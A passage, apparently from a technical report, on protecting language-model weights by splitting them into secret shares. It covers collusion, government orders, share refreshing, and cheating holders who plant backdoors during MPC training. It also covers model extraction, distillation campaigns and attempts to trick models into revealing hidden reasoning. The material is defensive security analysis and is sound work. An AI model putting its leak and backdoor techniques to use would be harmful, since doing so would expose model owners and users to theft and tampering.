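| Arrangement | Leaks tolerated | Losses tolerated | Holders needed to multiply, without triples | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (impossible) | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 3 | 11 (impossible) | 6 |

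The last row is the arrangement in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project. If its nine countries wanted to run the model on their shares, they would need a dealer they all trusted, or a slower protocol in which they made the triples together. Any four of them could also stop the model by refusing to take part. That may be good for a project meant to stop one country from taking over, but it also gives four countries a way to extract concessions from the other five.

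### Failures that have one cause

Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance of losing control of its share while the weights still matter, and these failures are independent. Two-of-three sharing fails if exactly two holders fail or if all three do. The chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. A single operator with readable weights would have failed 5% of the time, so splitting the weights cuts the risk to about a seventh.

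If there is also a 2% chance of a single event that exposes all the holders, such as a flaw in software they all use, the total probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or 2.7%. That event accounts for about three-quarters of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
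| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 2.003% |

Going from three holders to nine makes independent failures more than 200 times less likely, but adding holders can't bring the total probability of failure below 2%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good data on the real ones. Even so, a project that already has five holders would probably gain more from removing something they have in common than from recruiting a sixth.

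Many common causes reach only some of the holders. A designer can find the dangerous ones by counting how many holders each government, supplier and funder could reach. Any organisation that could reach *k* holders could expose the weights by itself. Adding holders does help here, as long as the new ones are beyond that organisation's reach. In a two-of-three system, no two holders can safely use the same cloud company, while in a five-of-nine system, four can.

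The developer can also split the weights in two stages. Suppose a single-stage split has nine holders and a threshold of five, and five of the holders are in one country. Those five could reach the threshold by themselves. The developer could instead split the weights among three countries with a threshold of two, then split each country's share among the organisations there. The first country's government would then get only one of the three national shares, however many holders the country had. This would complicate the joint computation, because the holders would have to work on shares of shares.

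A shared source of computing power is one of the hardest things for holders to avoid. To run a large model, each holder needs a lot of GPUs, and few organisations outside the big technology companies own enough. A university or a small government agency would probably rent them from one of only a few companies. While the model runs, each share is in the memory of a rented machine, where a dishonest administrator at the cloud company might be able to copy it. If three holders in three countries all rent from the same company, that administrator could copy all three shares.

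Hardware enclaves would make this harder and could prevent a holder from reading its own share. But if every holder uses the same chip, one flaw in the chip could expose every enclave.

The holders' software poses a similar problem. The model's developer is the natural choice to write it, because the developer knows the model best and has the most reason to make the software fast. But if every holder runs the developer's software, one faulty or malicious update could copy all the shares to one place. A holder that installs updates without checking them has to trust the developer almost as much as if the developer held the share. Holders could write their own versions from a public specification, but this would take much more work, and all the versions would have to agree on every message.

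Common funding gives less direct control over the shares. A funder that pays for every holder's machines can't read the shares, but it can threaten to stop paying or replace an uncooperative holder with a more cooperative one.

### When a government asks for the shares

A court order that reaches enough holders counts as collusion, even if every holder behaved lawfully and none of them wanted the weights.

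Putting the holders in different countries, so that no single government can give orders to *k* of them, helps only to the extent that those governments would resist one another. Close allies often share intelligence and carry out each other's legal requests, so for some purposes it makes sense to count them as one government.

The cloud provider's jurisdiction matters as well as the location of the machines. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its control, even if the data is stored abroad. If a European and an Asian holder both rent from an American cloud company, one American court could therefore reach both holders' data, at least for anything the company can read.

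The most independent holders would be in countries that distrust each other. Two rival governments are unlikely to pool their shares in secret. They are also more likely to refuse to run the model during a dispute, and the distance between them would slow every answer. The members of a project might accept these drawbacks if they worry about one powerful member, but a company that wants to sell a reliable service probably wouldn't.

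### No trace and no way back

When *k* holders pool their shares, the shares do not change. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that the party that split the secret can't tell that the holders have colluded unless it can listen to their communications, and can't prove it to a judge. In a two-of-three system, two holders can combine their shares without the third seeing anything unusual.

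Monitoring the network for large transfers would do little to stop holders from combining their shares. When two holders split a 70-billion-weight model, each share takes up 560 gigabytes, at 8 bytes per weight. SIGMA, one of the fastest MPC systems, would send an estimated 58 gigabytes per token for a model of this size, so a holder could hide its entire share in the normal traffic for about ten tokens. It could also bypass the network by handing over the share on disks.

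Colluding holders can use the model without rebuilding the weights. Dziembowski and colleagues describe an attack in which dishonest holders use MPC to learn what they want about the secret without showing each other their shares. For a language model, this would mean running the usual joint computation on questions nobody had approved. The conspirators wouldn't have to trust one another with the weights, and each could later say truthfully that it had never seen them.

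Pooling can't be undone. The developer can change every share the next day, but a complete copy of the weights still works.

Holders would also be constantly tempted to pool their shares, because a model that runs thousands of times slower on shares would run at full speed on the rebuilt weights. Even holders with no interest in stealing the model might want to rebuild it temporarily during an emergency or to clear a long queue of requests.

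### Threats of punishment

Mathematics can't prevent *k* holders from pooling their shares, so some cryptographers have tried to make pooling risky. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) imagine a buyer who advertises online for shares of a secret, offering each server a large payment and promising it immunity. They design the shares so that the secret's owner can trace a leaked share to the server that sold it and prove the sale in court.

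*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) covers the case where fewer than *k* servers offer their shares for sale in a "reconstruction box", a program that contains the leaked shares and outputs the secret once the buyer adds the missing ones. Suppose the threshold is three and a box contains the shares of holders A and C. In a simplified version of tracing, an investigator gives the box one share at a time. The box works with the share of B, D or E but fails with A's or C's, which it already contains, so the failures identify A and C as the sellers. Real schemes must also handle boxes built to mislead the investigator and prevent an owner from framing an innocent holder.

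This is useful against a holder that tries to sell its share alone. It does much less against *k* holders who pool their shares, because they can secretly rebuild the weights without building a box or selling anything.

The shares in the first scheme are also large. According to Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, their size grows with the square of the secret's size, though Boneh and colleagues' constructions are practical. Tracing seems better suited to a short decryption key than to terabytes of weights.

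Dziembowski and colleagues try to deter holders from pooling their shares. In their scheme, called secret sharing with snitching, each holder puts down a deposit. If enough holders rebuild the secret before the agreed time, at least one of them gets a proof of what they did. That holder can give the proof to a judge, which might be a program on a blockchain, and the judge confiscates the other holders' deposits. Each conspirator therefore has to worry that another will report it. A holder that follows the rules can't be framed, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire against it.

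Conspirators who use secure multi-party computation (MPC) were the hard case, because none of them sees anyone else's share. The scheme requires a huge number of hash computations to rebuild the secret. A hash function scrambles data into a short string with no useful algebraic structure. One computer can do these computations quickly, but they would take far too long under MPC, so the conspirators have to bring the data together on one machine, and whoever controls that machine gets the proof.

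Snitching is a poor fit for a running model because it works only when the secret is too hard to process under MPC, and joint custody requires the holders to process the weights under MPC all day. Snitching would not protect the ordinary shares they use for that. A project could use snitching for a backup copy of the weights, or perhaps for a decryption key that the holders rarely need. The deposits would also have to be very large, because a leading model can be worth billions of dollars.

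Neither method protects much against governments. A government can grant immunity by law, while the buyer in Goyal and colleagues' scenario can only promise it. A holder that obeys a valid order has a strong defence in court, even if the owner can prove which share it handed over. The government can also repay a lost deposit and forbid the holders to talk.

More fundamentally, snitching also fails against a government that has collected *k* shares. It relies on conspirators who don't trust each other, and only the government's own staff could inform on it. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude such cases, in which one party controls *k* holders.

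Owners of secrets are in a weaker position here than blockchain operators. A computer that breaks a blockchain's rules usually has to send a false message, so the other computers can see the violation and punish it. Leaking a secret requires no such message. According to a summary of later work on snitching published by IACR (2025), the cryptographers' professional association, this kind of leak is often impossible to detect.

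### Changing the shares

Holders can better defend against a thief who breaks into one organisation at a time. Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung compared this attacker in 1991 to a virus that moves from machine to machine. The thief may never control more than one holder at once, but can copy every share over several years.

The solution is to replace the shares regularly without changing the secret. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues published an efficient way to do this in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995). In the example from the start, holder A had 682 and holder B had 355, which add up to the weight 37 on a clock of 1,000. The holders agree on a random number, say 140. A adds it and gets 822, and B subtracts it and gets 215. The new shares still add up to 37. A thief who copied A's share last month and B's share today has 682 and 215, which add up to 897, and can't work out the weight from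 that.

In Shamir's scheme, each holder picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero and gives every other holder a point on it. They all add these points to their shares. This changes the curve that the shares lie on everywhere except at zero, where the secret is.

Suppose the earlier 5% chance of failure is per year, and the weights must stay secret for ten years. Without refreshing, each holder has a 40% chance of losing its share in that time, and two-of-three sharing fails about 35% of the time. If the holders refresh their shares once a year and remove any intruder each time, a thief has to get two shares within the same year, and the chance of failure over the decade falls to 7%. Refreshing doesn't protect against an event that exposes all the holders at once. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the total chance of failure over the decade, even with refreshing,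 is 24%.

Removing the intruder is the difficult part. An intruder who is still inside A's system during the refresh gets the new share too. The holders also have to delete all their old shares, including backups, because two holders that keep last year's shares can combine them at any time. But a court could order them not to delete anything.

The protocols for refreshing shares can also have security flaws. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, studied the two usual approaches, adding shares of zero and splitting the existing shares again. They found attacks on the first and reported that neither was secure against an attacker who moves between holders. They also worked out the conditions a secure version has to meet, so refreshing is still an option if the protocol is chosen carefully.

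Cryptographers designed refreshing for short keys, but it looks practical even for a very large model. With two holders, each share of a trillion-weight model is 8 terabytes. To refresh the shares, A generates 8 terabytes of random numbers and sends them to B, which takes about 1.8 hours at 10 gigabits per second. That is not much data for a system that already sends tens of gigabytes per token. Refreshing a 70-billion-weight model would take about as much traffic as ten tokens do with SIGMA.

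The holders could avoid nearly all of this traffic by agreeing on a short random seed and each expanding it into the same 8 terabytes. Each holder would still have to read, change and rewrite its whole file. But anyone who later obtained the seed could undo the refresh, and the protection would depend on the security of the random number generator.

In a system that reuses a masked copy of the weights, the holders have to refresh their shares of the mask as well.

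Under homomorphic encryption the holders would refresh their shares of the key, which take up megabytes at most. They could do it every hour.

### Firefox's two servers

Organisations already hold secret shares for one another in a few large systems, though none runs a language model. One of the simplest collects statistics from the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners*, the browser splits some of its usage data into two shares and sends them to servers belonging to two independent parties.

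Suppose Mozilla wants to know how many of three users have turned on a feature, and their answers are 1, 0 and 1. The browsers might split them like this, on a clock of 1,000:

| | First server | Second server | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 412 | 589 | 1 |
| User 2 | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| User 3 | 95 | 906 | 1 |
| Total | 237 | 765 | 2 |

Each server adds up its own column, and only the two totals are combined. Together they show that two users have the feature turned on, but not which two.

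This is the idea behind Prio, a scheme by Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs. Each browser also sends a proof, itself split into shares, that its answer is in the allowed range, so that no browser can distort the total by counting itself as a million users. Firefox uses Divvi Up, a service that belongs to ISRG, the American nonprofit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. Mozilla and ISRG jointly ran the servers for a 2024 test of advertising measurement. Mozilla still listed Divvi Up as a provider in 2026.

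Mozilla and ISRG are not especially independent share holders. Both are American, so one government could order both to hand over their shares. Mozilla also helped found Let's Encrypt, which ISRG runs. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* names two other funders of the service, one of which, Meta, is an advertising company. However, Divvi Up helped develop a public standard for the messages between servers, so each party can write its own software.

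Perfect independence matters less here, because a thief has little use for a record of which browser features people turn on. The servers' work is also light enough for an ordinary computer without a GPU. To count a million users, each server does a million additions and checks the proofs.

### World's iris database

World, formerly called Worldcoin, runs a much more demanding system. It gives people a digital identity after scanning their eyes with a device called an orb. To make sure nobody signs up twice, it compares each new person's iris codes with those of everyone who has already joined. A stolen iris code is a lasting problem because its owner can't get new eyes, so World stores the codes in shares.

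An iris code is a string of 12,800 bits. Bloemen and colleagues' system measures how similar two codes are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, as a linear layer does with weights and activations. It then compares the total with a cut-off. Because people tilt their heads, the system tries 31 rotations of each eye, or 62 codes per person. Three parties hold the shares, the threshold is two, and the protocol offers only semi-honest security.

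Checking one person against a database of 4.2 million codes takes 260 million of these comparisons. A second set of products handles the masks, which mark parts of the eye that an eyelash or eyelid covered. Together, the comparisons and mask products take about 6.7 trillion multiplications, roughly 1,000 times as many as LLaMA-7B needs for a token. In Bloemen and colleagues' tests, each party used eight H100 GPUs, and the three together checked 32 people in 1.9 seconds.

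The iris check is fast because it is shallow, with one layer of multiplications to LLaMA-7B's 32.

| Task | Multiplications | Layers in sequence | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one answer to a Firefox count | almost none | 1 | very few |
| Checking one person for World | 6.7 trillion | 1 | tens |
| One token from LLaMA-7B | 6.5 billion | 32 | about 1,200 |

(The last figure assumes the 38 rounds per layer that SIGMA needs for a smaller model.) World also needs only one check per person, while a chatbot might need to generate several hundred tokens for a single answer.

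Even in World's system, the nonlinear step is the slow part. The cut-off comparisons took 1.57 of the 1.9 seconds, and the multiplications took 0.37. At 21 bytes each, the comparisons for one person require each party to send about 5.5 gigabytes. The parties could send this quickly because their connections run at up to 3.2 terabits per second. A language model on the same equipment would probably run much faster than in the academic tests, which used far slower connections. But such connections normally exist only inside a data centre, and Bloemen and colleagues expected the parties' machines to be in the same one.

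### The organisations behind World's nodes

World has changed how many parties hold its shares and who they are. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security audit summary, covers a new version of the software that uses three nodes instead of two. In 2025 World handed the nodes to outside organisations. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists four: the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the South Korean university KAIST, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's technology, operates a node.

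UTEC, a Peruvian university, joined later in 2025, as MEXC's *Worldcoin Advances Quantum-Secure AMPC with UTEC Peru* reports. A University of Tokyo laboratory announced in April 2026 that it would also join, according to Washinmura's *University of Tokyo Matsuo & Iseki Lab Participates in World's Decentralized* (2026).

On paper, a German, a Korean and an American university are a strong group to hold the shares. They are under different governments, their staff have different employers, and they have no obvious reason to conspire. If each holds one share, no single government can order two of them to give theirs up.

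The machines are much less independent than the organisations. In 2025, every node was the same type of Amazon server with eight H100s, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). Their high-speed connections suggest that the servers were also close together. With a threshold of two, an intruder inside Amazon might need to compromise only two servers in one building, even if different universities were paying for them.

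The nodes also run the same software. World developed the system with four companies, TACEO, Inversed Tech, Modulus Labs and Automata. ID Tech's *Tools for Humanity Acquires Modulus Labs* reports that Tools for Humanity has since bought Modulus Labs, which wrote code for generating secret shares on users' phones. The code is open source, so the universities can examine it before they install it. This is a safeguard if they do so and then run the version they examined.

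Nethermind runs both a node and the database that stores the anonymised data. If the database contained more than one node's shares in a form that Nethermind could read, the company could recover the iris codes by itself. In its announcement, as Crowdfund Insider reports it, World says that no entity has access to the biometric data but doesn't explain how the database keeps the shares apart.

World has set up a governance board to supervise software updates and the choice of new operators. It is also developing hardware enclaves that would make it harder for operators to tamper with the nodes. Both measures would help against a dishonest university, but the system would still depend on Amazon, and with enclaves it would also depend on the chip maker.

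When World moved to its new system in 2025, the holders also converted a very large set of shares under MPC, without rebuilding the secret. In the new format, each holder needs about 51 kilobytes per eye for the code and its mask. For the nearly 7 million people who had signed up, that is about 700 gigabytes per holder, more than a two-holder share of a 70-billion-weight model. Refreshing the shares of such a model would be simpler than this conversion.

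World's engineers are now trying to reduce the amount of computing. Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a design that searches a network of similar codes instead of comparing a new code with every old one, though it occasionally misses a match. One reason for reducing the computing is to make it easier for new organisations to join. If a node needed only modest hardware, a university could keep it in its own basement instead of renting from Amazon. Holders of a large language model can't expect a similar reduction soon, because each of them has to compute with every weight the model uses.

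## Share holders who break the protocol, and what the answers give away

A share holder who sends wrong numbers during the joint computation can attack the weights without getting anyone else's share. World's iris system offers only semi-honest security, so it has no guaranteed protection against this. Of the 62 systems for running language models that Das and colleagues audited, 55 also assume that every party follows the protocol, four have malicious security, and three leave the matter unclear. Yet 49 of the 62 are meant to hide both the user's text and the weights.

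### What a wrong number can reveal

In the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5 on a clock of 100, holder A ended up with 63 and holder B with 72. If B adds 10 to its share, the two shares total 45 instead of 35. A can't notice, because 82 looks as random as 72. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues explain in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) that nearly all semi-honest protocols have this weakness. A cheating party can't see the numbers it is helping to multiply, but it can add any amount it chooses to the result.

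A holder who adds errors to the computation can expose secrets as well as give the user a wrong answer. Suppose holder B adds 10 to a value that the holders then multiply by a secret bit. The error disappears if the bit is 0, but stays and may spoil the answer if the bit is 1. B can submit the question itself, see whether the answer is wrong, and so learn the bit. Nonlinear steps use many secret bits whose values depend on the weights. In 2021 Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a user who takes part in the computation can steal a server's weights by adding errors.

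Fear for its reputation can keep an established company from cheating, as people who defend semi-honest protocols often argue, but only if somebody would catch it. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether anyone would catch a cheater when several servers train a model on secret-shared data and one of them cheats. They used small models and standard datasets, including census records and pictures of clothing.

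The cheating server could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The backdoors worked almost every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy fell by at most 4%, so a routine test would probably miss them. The server could also make it 2 to 40 times easier to identify people whose records were in the training data. In another test, it targeted the data from California, and accuracy fell by 7.2% there and by 2.7% in the other states. It could also reconstruct training images almost perfectly, but this ruined the model and would have been obvious.

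Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocol instead of running it, and their largest models were tiny by current standards. They expect the attacks to work on larger models too, but haven't shown it. Still, reputation is a poor safeguard if a holder can cheat undetected, and a holder that wants a model worth billions of dollars has more reason to try than most.

### Tags, spare copies and stopping

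One way to catch altered numbers is to use a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed here by multiplying the value by a secret key. Each holder has only a share of the key, so none of them knows it.

Suppose the value is 35, the key is 17, and numbers wrap around at 101. The tag is 17 × 35 = 595, which wraps around to 90. When the two holders open the value, each multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. If neither has cheated, the two differences add up to zero.

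| | Holder A | Holder B | Total on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 60 | 76 | 35 |
| Key | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Tag | 22 | 68 | 90 |
| Check if both are honest | 10 | 91 | 0 |
| Check if B adds 10 to the value | 21 | 11 | 32 |

To hide its change, B would also have to add 17 × 10 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the 17. It has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly here, and almost no chance on a clock of realistic size. Both holders must also commit to their check results before seeing each other's. Otherwise, B could wait for A's 21 and reply with 80 to make the total zero.

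The size of the clock also affects how easily B can guess the correct tag. On a clock of 100, adding 50 to the value changes the correct tag by 0 if the key is even or 50 if it is odd, so B could guess right half the time. Clocks that wrap at a power of two, which processors handle best, have the same problem. Protocols for them can add extra digits to the values and tags to make guessing harder.

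Replicated sharing allows another check, because two of the three holders have a copy of every piece. When holder 0 needs the piece it lacks, both of the others can send it, and if the copies differ, one of them is wrong. This check doesn't catch a false product, because each holder contributes a new number that nobody else has yet. *High-throughput secure three-party computation for malicious adversaries and an honest majority*, by Furukawa, Lindell and colleagues (2017), modified a fast semi-honest protocol for three parties to withstand one malicious party.

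Mosformer, the system by Cheng and colleagues, combines tags with redundant work. Each pair of the three holders runs its own version of a comparison, using keys that the third holder made. The pair first tests whether the keys are well formed, in case the third holder cheated. If at most one holder is dishonest, at least one pair is honest, and a MAC check catches errors that the other pairs introduce. Because the holders deal keys to one another, the system needs no outside dealer.

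If a check fails, the holders abort: they stop and release nothing. They have to finish checking before they release an answer, because a wrong answer might contain the secret bit the cheat was looking for. Aborting protects the weights, but a dishonest holder can still stop every computation, and an abort doesn't always show who caused it. The holders would also need a rule for what to do after an abort, because software that retries automatically gives the cheat another chance.

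These protections end once two of the three holders cheat together, since those two could simply pool their shares.

### The price of checking

Cheng and colleagues also built a semi-honest version of Mosformer by removing the checks, so comparing the two versions shows how much overhead malicious security adds. The table gives their results for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights. The input was 64 tokens long, and the servers were on a 1-gigabit local network.

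| | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 9.7 seconds | 39.3 seconds | 4.0 times |
| Time to prepare | 160 seconds | 274 seconds | 1.7 times |
| Traffic to answer | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8 times |
| Traffic to prepare | 20.2 GB | 33.7 GB | 1.7 times |

For BERT-base, the checks tripled the time to answer. They slow the preparation less, and preparation takes most of the time with or without the checks, so the total time for GPT-2 rises by a factor of only about 1.8.

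Cheng and colleagues point out that Mosformer, even with malicious security, answers faster than several semi-honest systems, including BumbleBee, which took 124 seconds on the same GPT-2 task. But BumbleBee needs no preparation, and Mosformer's preparation and answer together take 313 seconds. Like SIGMA, Mosformer therefore suits a service that gets only occasional questions and can prepare in advance.

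Nobody has measured how much these checks would slow down a model with 70 billion weights. If they made SIGMA's projected 115 seconds three or four times longer, each token would take six to eight minutes, not counting preparation. That is a significant slowdown, but secret sharing already makes inference a thousand or more times slower. If the weights are valuable enough to justify that, it would make little sense to leave out the checks to avoid a further fourfold slowdown.

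More holders make the checks harder. In earlier systems with malicious security, the traffic for nonlinear steps grew with the square of the number of parties, so going from three holders to nine would have multiplied it by nine. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this traffic grow in direct proportion to the number of parties, so the same change would multiply it by three. The system ran up to 18.9 times faster than general-purpose MPC frameworks with malicious security. The slower growth in traffic matters most for international projects, which would probably want more than three holders.

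The holders could also check only the most vulnerable steps. Jagielski and colleagues suggest fully protecting softmax during training, because it took less than 1% of the computing time in one system. This would stop several of their attacks, including the one on California's data, but not all the backdoors. They also considered checking a random sample of multiplications, but don't know how to do it without either losing the savings or showing a cheating holder which ones it can change without being caught.

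Checking takes much less work when the weights don't have to be secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a user send private questions to two malicious servers and verify the answers, while the servers do nothing beyond running the model. The method works with Llama 2 70B and needs only 179 megabytes of storage on the user's device. But it is for models whose weights are public, so it can't replace the more demanding protocols here.

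### Agreeing on the program

MPC computes whatever the parties agree to compute. Jagielski and colleagues describe its standard model as a box that stores secret values, works on them when all the parties tell it to, and reveals whatever outputs they ask for. A program that outputs the weights is therefore as valid as one that answers questions, and malicious security would guarantee that the weights came out correctly.

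A careful holder would reject a program that openly prints the weights, so a less obvious leak is more likely. For example, an update presented as a way to speed up softmax might reuse a random mask, or a diagnostic log might record unmasked activations. Each holder therefore has to check the program and every update for itself.

A reviewer can start by finding every place where the program opens a value. Normal operation opens huge numbers of masked values, so the reviewer has to confirm that each one has a fresh mask that covers its whole range. The reviewer also has to check what leaves the system on purpose: answers for users, new shares for a replacement holder, and possibly activations for researchers or a backup. Each of these should need separate approval. A holder could keep its own list of permitted releases and run software that refuses everything else.

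Strict limits on what the system releases help even when reviewers miss a malicious update. Suppose the update hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so sending 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take about 37 billion tokens. At the 74,000 tokens a day estimated for SIGMA on a very fast link, that would take more than a thousand years. Sending the weights could take minutes if the program can write to a log file that leaves the building.

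A reproducible build, in which the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file, helps the holders confirm that they have the program they reviewed. Each holder compiles the code on its own machine, and they compare short fingerprints of the results. Matching fingerprints show that nobody added anything to one holder's copy or on the developer's build server, but they don't show that the source code is safe. The fingerprints will also match if all the holders use the same tampered compiler.

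A fingerprint also can't show what another holder is running. Malicious security partly solves this, because a holder that runs a different computation will send numbers that fail the checks. But a holder can pass every check and still copy its share to a second disk.

Separate reviews help because one objection is enough to stop an update. If each of three reviewers had a 70% chance of spotting a planted flaw, and their chances were independent, at least one would spot it 97% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent, because they may have similar training, read the same explanation from the developer, and overlook the same subtle mistake. They will also be under pressure when an update fixes an urgent security hole, which makes such an update a good place to hide a new hole. The holders could agree beforehand to shut the service down in an emergency until they have reviewed the fix.

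None of these reviews covers the weights, because no reviewer can read them. If someone planted a backdoor in the model during training, the holders would run the backdoor even while following the protocol correctly.

### Three things an outsider can copy

The answers users get contain information about the model, even if the holders are honest, the program is safe, and the cryptography is perfect.

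No one has recovered all the exact weights of a large language model from its answers alone. There are too many weights, and the nonlinear steps between layers prevent an attacker from solving for them with simple equations. An attacker who wants the exact weights would do better to target the shares, or activations that the holders have carelessly revealed.

Users can recover part of a model if the service gives out its output scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, demonstrated this in 2024. In LLaMA-7B, for example, the last matrix turns 4,096 activations into 32,000 scores, so the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Collecting enough lists of scores reveals this number, which is the width of the model, and the last matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates.

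Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. In LLaMA-7B, the last matrix has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total, so this kind of theft leaves almost all of the model secret.

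Distillation copies a model's abilities rather than its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too by asking the stronger model a very large number of questions and training on the answers. The resulting model has different weights and may have a different design, but it can learn many of the same skills.

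### Distillation on an industrial scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies that they say have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and proxy services, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and automatically switched routes when one was blocked. The agencies say this saved the companies money and greatly shortened the development of their own models.

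Some distillers also want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows how to work through a problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes an operation that began by early July and tricked OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. The operators needed only to ask the models questions, not to break encryption or get into a database, so secret-sharing the weights would not have stopped them.

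For now, the slowness of MPC would be a considerable obstacle. If the exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 500 tokens of output, they totaled about 8 billion tokens. A secret-shared model producing 74,000 tokens a day would need about 300 years to generate that many. This protection will weaken as the protocols get faster.

### Which limits help

The easiest limit is to release only the chosen token, without the scores. This removes the information that Carlini and colleagues used. It also gives distillers less to learn from, because a full list of scores shows the probability the model assigns to every alternative.

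Hiding a model's reasoning seems to help a lot against distillation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The figure is for reasoning tokens, and distillers can still train on final answers, so it doesn't show that their models became 90% less useful.

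Joint custody requires hiding the model's reasoning from the share holders as well as the users. A holder that could read the reasoning and answers produced for every user would have an enormous free training set. To prevent this, the holders can keep each new token split into shares and send the shares of the final answer to the user's device, which combines them. This requires a secret table lookup for each token, which adds little work compared with the activation functions the holders already compute.

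Keeping prompts secret from the holders prevents them from finding distillers by reading their prompts. The holders can still see who pays, how often each account is active and how long its requests are. But distillers who spread 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts would average only about 670 per account, which many honest customers would exceed. The holders could limit each account's use and check customers' identities, or run a detector on the secret-shared text, which would take extra computation. They could also give up users' privacy and read the prompts, since protecting the weights doesn't require secret prompts.

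Limits on accounts don't stop people from collecting answers elsewhere, because the holders have no technical control over who sees an answer once a customer has it. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model than from querying it directly.

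How much distillation matters depends on what the holders want to protect. A company could lose much of its lead over competitors through the model's answers alone. Holders who mainly worry about a dangerous skill, such as designing a biological weapon, have a better defence, because they can filter out answers on that subject. A distiller then gets few examples to learn from, while a thief with the weights could run the model without the filter.

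## Training a model without any party seeing its weights

A thief doesn't need the shares if a readable copy of the weights survives somewhere else. Ordinary training creates many such copies. The weights sit in the memory of thousands of GPUs, and the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model, so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. Saving one checkpoint a day for three months leaves about 90 copies, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model.

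The developer can wipe its disks in front of witnesses before the holders take over, but the witnesses can't confirm that nobody copied the weights earlier, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. Inspectors could watch the data centre from the first day of training and check everything that leaves it. Alternatively, hardware enclaves could hold the weights throughout the run and release only shares. Either measure would make a hidden copy less likely, but the holders would have to trust the inspectors or the chip maker.

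The holders can train a model on shares from the start, so that no complete copy of its weights exists at any point. A new model begins with random weights, which the holders can generate jointly, as Keller and Sun do in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2022).

### One training step

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and the input is 3. The model predicts 2 × 3 = 6, but the right answer is 5, so the error is 1. To reduce the error, training computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the error. Here the gradient is the error times the input, or 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, and the prediction falls to 5.1.

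In a model with many layers, the input 3 came from an earlier layer, whose weights also need correcting. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the weight, 1 × 2 = 2, and passes the result back to that layer as its error. It repeats this from the last layer to the first.

Serving the model takes one multiplication per weight for every token, weight times input. Training adds two more, error times input and error times weight. The weights, inputs and errors are all split into shares, and the holders multiply them with the same protocols they would use to serve the model.

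In a language model, the first error is easy to compute because it takes only a subtraction, which the parties can do without exchanging messages. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.7, the error for that token is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. For every other token, the error is the probability the model gave it.

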